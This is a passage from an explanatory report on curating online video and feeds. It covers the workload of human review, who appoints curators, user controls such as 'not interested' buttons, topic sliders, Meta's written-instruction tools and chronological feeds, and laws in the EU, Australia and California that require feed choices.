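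By September 2024, more than 10,000 volunteers had made over 190,000 comparisons and scored more than 35,000 videos, about as many as YouTube receives in two and a half minutes. The researchers tested the scoring with simulated users and report that several active volunteers liked the results. This is some evidence that the method combines judgements sensibly, but it doesn't show that people who watch the highest-scoring videos are better informed as a result.

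### Reviewing what arrives

Paid reviewers could cover more. YouTube puts uploads at over 20 million videos a day. If a reviewer spent one minute on each, the work would take

20,000,000 minutes ÷ 480 minutes per shift ≈ 42,000 eight-hour shifts a day

This would take about 58,000 reviewers working five-day weeks, a huge workforce but far smaller than the millions needed to approve every recommendation. A reviewer could recognise many clips of cats in one minute, but could not check an hour-long podcast about vaccines in that time. Reviewers would also need to understand dozens of languages.

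Most uploads hardly need checking, because almost nobody watches them. In *TubeStats and TokStats*, Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) estimate view counts from random samples of videos, which they find by searching for randomly generated addresses. About two thirds of YouTube videos have fewer than 150 views, and a video with 1,000 views is in the top tenth. If new uploads follow the same pattern and YouTube reviewed a video only once it reached 1,000 views, the daily load would fall to about two million videos. At one minute per video, that would take roughly 4,200 shifts.

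Viewing time is even more concentrated. According to research by the consultancy Omdia, reported in Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026), the least-watched 99% of videos account for only 9% of viewing time. The most-watched 1% of a day's uploads would be 200,000 videos. About 4,200 reviewers on duty could spend ten minutes on each, and their decisions would cover about 91% of viewing time.

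Nobody knows in advance which videos will become popular. If a service reviews videos only after they reach a thousand views, a thousand people may see something terrible first, and a video that spreads quickly may reach a million before anyone reviews it. Popularity is also a poor guide to some harms. A video that encourages self-harm may have only 300 viewers, but they may be the people most likely to act on it. Reviewers would still need software, complaints or both to find dangerous videos with small audiences.

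Older videos would add to the work. Spending a minute on each of 300 million videos, which is one per cent of 30 billion, would take 625,000 shifts. YouTube would have to do this only once, except for old videos that suddenly become popular again.

### Choosing what gets in

A curated pool avoids most of this work because nothing enters until someone has approved it. The amount of reviewing then depends on how much the audience needs rather than on how much people upload. Such a pool suits children's services, since young children don't need millions of videos and one bad one can frighten them.

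Suppose a service wants 10,000 children's videos with an average length of ten minutes, and two people watch each one in full. That takes 200,000 minutes, so 20 reviewers working eight hours a day could finish in 21 working days. A child who watched for an hour a day would need more than four and a half years to watch them all. Software could safely do much of the ranking, because even a bad recommendation would be a video that two adults had approved.

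A separate children's app, such as YouTube Kids (launched in 2015), has this advantage only if people check what goes into it. If software selects the videos, parents are relying on a filter. Even if people approve every video, that doesn't protect a child from the combined effect of many similar ones.

Pools of human-approved videos also leave out material that people would value. A small producer with an excellent series about beetles may wait months for a reviewer, while a large studio has staff to handle applications. Older children want music, jokes and news from this week, which a slow approval process can't provide. For adults, a pool small enough for people to check would exclude most of what makes an open video site valuable, including repair instructions for a discontinued dishwasher.

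### Who appoints the curators

Whoever appoints the curators can give them aims that have little to do with users. China's regulations on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, are an example. They require services to provide for manual intervention and to promote material that fits "mainstream" values in prominent places such as front pages and lists of popular searches. The regulations let people override the software, as many advocates of human control would like, but officials can decide which values count as mainstream, and an editor who disagrees with them has little protection.

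Other arrangements have weaker versions of the same problem. A commercial publisher can tell its editors to pursue clicks, a public broadcaster can tell them to attract regular viewers, and Tournesol's organisers decide whose email address earns full trust. Readers who object can leave a newspaper fairly easily, and a public broadcaster's audience can complain through political and legal channels. Users of a dominant video service have fewer ways to influence its curators, so it is more important that outsiders can at least see what those curators promote.

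Published records help researchers study human curation. Bilibili, a large Chinese video site, releases its Weekly Picks in numbered issues, and *BiliPicks* (2026) brings together seven years of them with viewers' comments. The site's index lists 371 issues and omits number 105. Researchers can use such a record to see whether the picks have shifted towards certain subjects or kinds of creator, but it doesn't show which videos the editors rejected or whether someone outside the editorial team asked them to. To judge the curators' independence, researchers would also need the editors' instructions and the names of the people who issued them.

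## How much control users gain from settings and opt-outs

People who distrust a service's engineers and editors can still try to direct their own feeds. Most large services offer buttons and settings, some now accept written instructions, and several governments want people to be able to switch personalisation off. These controls differ in the input they give the recommender and in what can override them.

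| Control | What enters the system | What can override or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" button | One negative example | Time, later behaviour and many other signals |
| Topic settings | More or less weight for a subject, or a list of blocked words | Posts that the software assigns to the wrong subject |
| Reset | A cleared record of interests | Everything the user does next |
| Written instructions | Software's interpretation of a request | An expiry date and other signals |
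| Outside ranking service | A complete order of posts | The host's moderation and its rules on access |
| Personalisation off | A fixed rule, such as newest first | The list of accounts the user already follows |

### What a "not interested" button does

Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in 2022, and Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) explains how they work. As in X's search for candidate posts, one neural network represents the user and another represents the post. Facebook's representation of the user includes any use of the buttons. Together, the networks predict which button the user would press under the post, and this prediction raises or lowers the post's ranking score.

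The engineers had little data on the "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, because someone who likes or comments on posts every day might press one of them once a month. They therefore trained the networks on likes and shares first and on button presses afterwards. They also trained the model to predict which of the two buttons a person would press. If they had trained it to predict whether a person would press either one, it would have predicted almost no presses and barely changed the ranking. The finished model predicts a choice for everyone, including people who have never used the buttons.

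A single press of "Show less" is also ambiguous. In Meta's example, someone presses it under a cousin's post about a new convertible, and the system has to infer whether they want fewer posts from the cousin or fewer posts about cars.

The buttons also change the scores of a post and others like it only temporarily, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026. The same page lists many other predictions that affect the ranking, such as how long the user will look at a post and whether they will share it. Someone who presses "Show less" under videos of road accidents but watches them to the end gives the system conflicting evidence about whether they want to see such videos.

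In 2022, Mozilla tested YouTube's feedback controls with 22,722 volunteers. They installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube a different kind of feedback depending on the volunteer's group, and sent nothing for the control group. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the viewing history 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. YouTube replied that it doesn't intend its controls to block whole topics or viewpoints.

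Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick got a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023). They used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly applied a single control. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page, but no control had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. The automated accounts did little except reject the topic, while Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube normally. Someone who presses the button occasionally and otherwise watches as before will probably get a result closer to Mozilla's.

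Both audits are older than the tools Meta introduced in 2026. Even placebo controls can make users more satisfied, according to research cited in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services* (König, 2022), so auditors of the newer tools will have to count recommendations rather than rely on asking people whether they feel in control.

### Topic settings and resets

A topic setting covers more posts than a button press does. TikTok's "Manage Topics", launched in 2024, has sliders for subjects such as sport, travel and food. In 2025 TikTok added filters that also catch related words, so that a user who blocks "remodeling" no longer gets "renovation" either, as Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) describes. The sliders only change how often a subject appears. TikTok states that they don't eliminate it, notes the news-recommender researcher Trattner (2026),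 in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*

Blocked words filter out posts even when the recommender predicts a high chance of a like. Meta's *User Control*, a list of the company's settings from March 2026, gives the example of a vegetarian who hides suggested posts with "meat" or "carnivore diet" in the caption or hashtags. The filter will miss a steak video captioned "Sunday!", and it may hide a recipe for meat-free lasagne. Other settings on the list let people stop recommendations of political posts or pause all suggested posts in a feed for 30 days.

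Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users the subjects that the software predicts they care about and lets them add or remove some. It launched for Instagram's short videos in December 2025 and expanded to the main feed in June 2026. Seeing the list helps users notice wrong guesses, which they need to do before they can correct them. But subjects cover only part of what people like. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a good match also depends on a video's sound, production style and mood, and on the viewer's motivation. A person who enjoys quiet cooking videos but hates loud ones can't express this through a setting for food.

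Instagram also lets users reset their recommendations so that the system can learn their preferences afresh. The accounts they follow stay unless they remove them. A reset discards useful preferences along with unwanted ones, and it doesn't stop the system from relearning an interest the user wanted to remove.

### Written instructions

In February 2026 Meta introduced Dear Algo, a tool on Threads, its text-based social network. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, such as posts about podcasts. The request changes the user's feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. Meta first offered the tool in the United States, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom.

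Few people recovering from a miscarriage would want to announce that they can't bear to see baby photographs, though public requests are fine for topics like basketball. In June, Threads added a private version of these requests called "Your Algo", which lets users choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days, so someone who is grieving would have to renew it at least once a week.

Facebook got its own version of "Your Algorithm" on October 13, 2026. Users can edit a list of inferred interests or type what they want into a chatbot, and large language models interpret the request. Meta promises that recommendations will adapt "within the same session" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested" (Hutchinson,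 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). The answer could clarify whether the user was reacting to the person or the subject of the post.

Written instructions are easier to give than slider settings, and they can express combinations such as more local news but fewer disaster videos. However, users can't tell how much an instruction counts. Meta didn't disclose how it weights Dear Algo requests or handles conflicts between them, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Facebook combines instructions with its existing signals. An interest that a user adds gets extra weight for a limited period, according to a Meta engineering post described by Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*. An immediate change in the feed therefore shows that the instruction had an effect, but that effect may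 not last.

Meta has commercial reasons to offer these tools, since a feed that suits people better may also hold their attention for longer. Its managers also point to users' sense of agency. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces what appears to be a post in which Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, observes that as software gets better at predicting what people want, "our sense of agency gets smaller". Tools that restore this sense do not necessarily give users more control.

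### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Trattner imagines someone whose friend is being tested for a serious illness, and who spends two weeks reading everything about it. The results are reassuring and both friends move on, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. Trattner asks why last month's behaviour should count for more than what a person deliberately asks for today.

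An invented example shows how much depends on the design. Suppose that after the two weeks of reading, the illness has a strength of 1.0 in the user's profile. She asks to see less of it, which lowers the strength by 0.8. She then watches one related video a week, perhaps because someone sends it to her, and each video adds 0.1.

| Weeks after the request | Request fades by half each week | Request lasts, but behaviour can offset it | Request excludes the topic |
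|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | No recommendations |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | No recommendations |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | No recommendations |
| 4 | 1.35 | 0.60 | No recommendations |
| 8 | 1.80 | 1.00 | No recommendations |

Recommendations about the illness return to their earlier level after two weeks if the effect of her request fades, or after eight weeks if the request stays in force but is weighed against her behaviour. She can't tell which design the system uses on the day she makes the request.

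Trattner thinks that when a user explicitly pauses or removes a topic, that choice should last for the stated period unless the user changes it. He also wants services to let people suspend one inferred interest while keeping the rest, and to explain what they will show instead. Services could still adapt how they apply "show less" requests based on behaviour, as long as users know this. He would have auditors check whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often than a suitable baseline.

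One objection to strict exclusions is that people change their minds without updating their settings. A man who excludes football after a bad season and then reads about it every day in August probably wants it back. Strict exclusions also make classification mistakes more serious. If a user excludes a disease and the filter wrongly applies that exclusion to a charity run, the run will stay hidden for months. Trattner expects such mistakes and wants services to show users how they interpreted a request, so that users can correct the interpretation.

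When a user has set an exclusion, the service should not let behaviour silently override it. If a football fan's viewing conflicts with an exclusion he has set, the service can ask whether he wants to lift it. Silent overrides most hurt the people who set exclusions because they didn't trust their own behaviour. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the impulsive self's viewing cancels an instruction the thoughtful self gave.

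### Choosing who does the ranking

People can also hand the whole ranking to someone else. Prem and colleagues recommend this "unbundling", and Bluesky already allows a version of it by letting anyone run a feed service. When a user opens such a feed, the outside service returns an ordered list of post identifiers, and Bluesky's software fetches the posts and leaves out those from accounts the user has blocked. The service can use any rule, including chronological order within one subject or a model of its own.

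The host still decides which posts exist on the network and whether outside services may connect to it. On a platform that doesn't cooperate, a browser extension can reorder the feed, as in the experiments on X, but it mostly has to work with the posts the platform sends. An outside service may also need a lot of information about its users, and it might not treat them any better than the platform did, since it could also be designed to increase engagement.

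A service could instead offer several rankings of its own. *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account* (Harambam and Makhortykh, 2019) describes a prototype news site that did this. For each article, the site showed how many people with similar reading histories had read it and how many with dissimilar ones. Readers could choose the "Explorer", which put articles popular with dissimilar readers first, the "Diplomat", which alternated between articles popular with similar and dissimilar readers, or the "Wizard", which ordered articles at random. The site also had sliders for topics and a summary of the reader's own history.

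The researchers discussed the prototype with 21 Dutch news readers in four focus groups. Participants liked being able to see their profile and influence the algorithm, particularly when they could use this to reach a personal goal. Some had doubts, and one thought such tools would give only "an illusion of transparency and control" because the business behind them would still depend on collecting data. The articles contained placeholder text and nobody used the site at home, so the study shows people's opinions of the idea but not whether they would keep using it.

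Choosing among three named rankings takes a reader much less effort than adjusting nineteen sliders. It also makes the designer's decisions more important, because the designer has to decide what counts as the other side in the "Diplomat" ranking.

### What happens when people switch personalisation off

A chronological feed removes the predictions altogether. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of one with Meta, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They recruited 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users in the United States. For three months around the 2020 election, a random part of each sample saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual algorithm.

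People with the chronological feed used the services less. On Facebook, participants with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which is about a fifth less time than the algorithmic group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). On Instagram, the figures were 107% and 84%, or about a ninth less time.

Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feeds on both services showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, people also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. An algorithm can therefore increase incivility while limiting unreliable news, and a user who switches it off loses both effects. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

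A smaller experiment on Twitter (now X) suggests something similar. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) compared a week of each type of feed and found that the algorithmic feed contained less news, but of higher quality. Participants' views of the platform and of their information hardly changed, even though the content changed quickly and substantially, so people may not notice much of how switching feeds helps or harms them.

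In their experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of turning the feed algorithm on and off. They surveyed people before and after the change and recorded their feeds with a browser extension. Turning the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Opinions on the war in Ukraine shifted too.

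Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. This was partly because people kept following the activists it had led them to, as Gauthier and colleagues found, so those activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. To undo more of the algorithm's influence, a user would have to go through perhaps several hundred accounts and remember which ones they had chosen on their own.

The comparison between the two directions is less reliable than either result alone. The researchers assigned feeds at random, but people had chosen their original feeds, and those who preferred a chronological feed may have been easier to influence in other ways. Opinions may also persist simply because people remember the arguments that persuaded them after the source disappears.

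Switching to a chronological feed also changes how attention is divided among the accounts a user already follows. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models this with data on which prominent accounts people retweet. In the model, a chronological feed reduces engagement on average but spreads it more evenly across those accounts, because it no longer promotes the ones that similar users like. Smaller accounts benefit, though most users would never connect this with a setting on their own phone.

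### Laws that require a choice

The European Union already requires some of these controls. Under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, it must let users reach the setting directly and change it at any time. Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines to give each recommender at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling.

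Trattner points out that neither article requires a full reset. The articles also do not specify how long an instruction must last. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback with swift and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms meet their legal duty to protect minors. The Digital Fairness Act, which was still in preparation in November 2026, could deal with unfair personalisation.

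On September 8, 2026, Australia proposed a plan called "My Feed, My Way" that would make social media companies offer everyone over 16 a feed limited to accounts they follow, as an alternative to personalised recommendations. Companies would have to tell new and existing users about the option and could face penalties of up to AU$109.2 million (about US$79 million), according to *Australia Makes Social Media Algorithms Optional* (Jungco, 2026). The government released draft legislation for what it called targeted consultation, so the plan was not yet law.

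In Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (2026), Brooke Nickel, a public health researcher at the University of Sydney, welcomed the plan because it could protect people from repeated exposure to misleading health claims. A follow-only feed would help someone whose feed had filled with strangers selling supplements, though it would still show unreliable claims from accounts they follow. The Facebook and Instagram results are also a reason for caution, because the chronological feeds there contained more material from untrustworthy sources.

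California's SB 976 requires a parent's permission before a social media service may show teenagers recommended posts from other users. Meta is challenging the law in *Meta v. Bonta*, mainly arguing that choosing and arranging posts is speech protected by the First Amendment. In September 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a supporting brief in the federal appeals court with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. The groups also argue that the law violates teenagers' own rights by stopping them from relying on tools that help them find other people's speech, as Mackey (2026) explains in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*.

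Supporters of the law can fairly reply that it bans no posts and that a teenager who knows what to look for can still search for the same material. But a gay teenager in a small town may not know which accounts to search for, and may have good reasons not to ask a parent for permission. The European and Australian rules avoid this difficulty because the person who uses the feed makes the choice, but they do less than the law for a fourteen-year-old who would never choose to turn recommendations off.

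### Whether individual choice is enough

Controls can't help people who don't know about them or don't want to use them. In the survey that accompanied the 2023 YouTube audit, 44% of 300 American adults didn't know that the "not interested" button existed. One of the Dutch news readers said they wouldn't bother changing so many settings, because scrolling past dull headlines was easy. Trattner concedes that better controls cannot replace safe defaults.

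Designers can reduce the effort of changing settings. A follow-up question reaches people who would never open a settings page, and Australia's notification rule would show every user the choice. But users will start to dismiss a prompt that appears too often. The number of people who choose a follow-only feed will also depend on which option the company presents first and how it describes the other.

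Even if many people used these controls, they might not solve problems that affect society as a whole. Someone who leaves a feed full of angry posts still lives among voters who read one. König adds that someone could use the controls to make their news more one-sided and become more entrenched in extreme views. That user would have more control, but some of the harm might fall on other people.

If enough people opted out of engagement ranking, publishers would have less reason to write for it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm made readers feel worse about their political opponents than posts from a chronological feed did. It also notes that the experiment by Guess and colleagues couldn't capture changes in what people post. A mass switch might therefore do more good than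 the experiments suggest, but it could also do new harm, since a chronological feed rewards whoever posts most often. Experiments on individual users can't show which effect would be larger.

### Describing oneself in the machine's terms

König has a different objection. Even when controls work perfectly, the people who use them gain control but also learn to see themselves through the system's categories. To set a recommender's parameters, they have to translate their goals into quantities the system can handle, such as how much diversity or negativity they want and how far popularity should count. Few people know this in advance, so they try different settings and see what feels right. König compares the process to a psychological test that users give themselves.

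Once a filter setting exists, users can't avoid choosing a trade-off, because leaving the default in place also accepts one. Suppose 20 of the next 100 posts are about disasters. A strict filter hides 19 of them, along with 12 other posts, including the local newspaper's report on a flooded road. A loose filter hides only 12 of the disaster posts and 2 others. To choose between them, the user has to decide how many unwanted disaster posts she would put up with to avoid missing one local report, which she has probably never considered.

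König's concern is close to Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein's worry about people adapting to technical systems, and he draws on the same work by Langdon Winner. He grants that all tools require some adaptation and that adapting can be good for people. In the food-delivery project that Stray and colleagues describe, participants had to give explicit weights to criteria such as a district's poverty and the travel time. Some noticed that they had been applying their own rules inconsistently, and said that the scores helped them reconcile conflicting beliefs. But König argues that most people who adjust a feed want fewer bad recommendations rather than self-knowledge.

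König considers software that would learn a person's values by observing them, so that nobody has to enter numbers. But if the person regularly gives in to desires they would rather resist, the software may learn to satisfy those desires. He therefore thinks it would have to learn which desires people want to have, which systems in 2022 could not do. He also suggests teaching people about the trade-off so that they can refuse it when they choose.

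The objection applies to some controls more than others. Users don't have to describe themselves to block an account or choose a chronological feed. Written instructions weaken the objection further, because users can phrase a request as they would to a friend, such as "fewer disaster videos, but keep my local paper." But the language model still has to translate the request into categories and weights, which users can no longer see unless the service displays them.

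People also tend to reveal more when they write a request than when they move a slider. Someone who asks for fewer baby photographs, for example, may explain why. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16 of that year it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise both posts and advertisements. This is the kind of thing König had in mind when he warned that, under the present business model, giving users control would probably lead services to probe them further. A rule that services may use an instruction only to carry it out would remove much of that risk and let people explain what they want without supplying material for advertisers.
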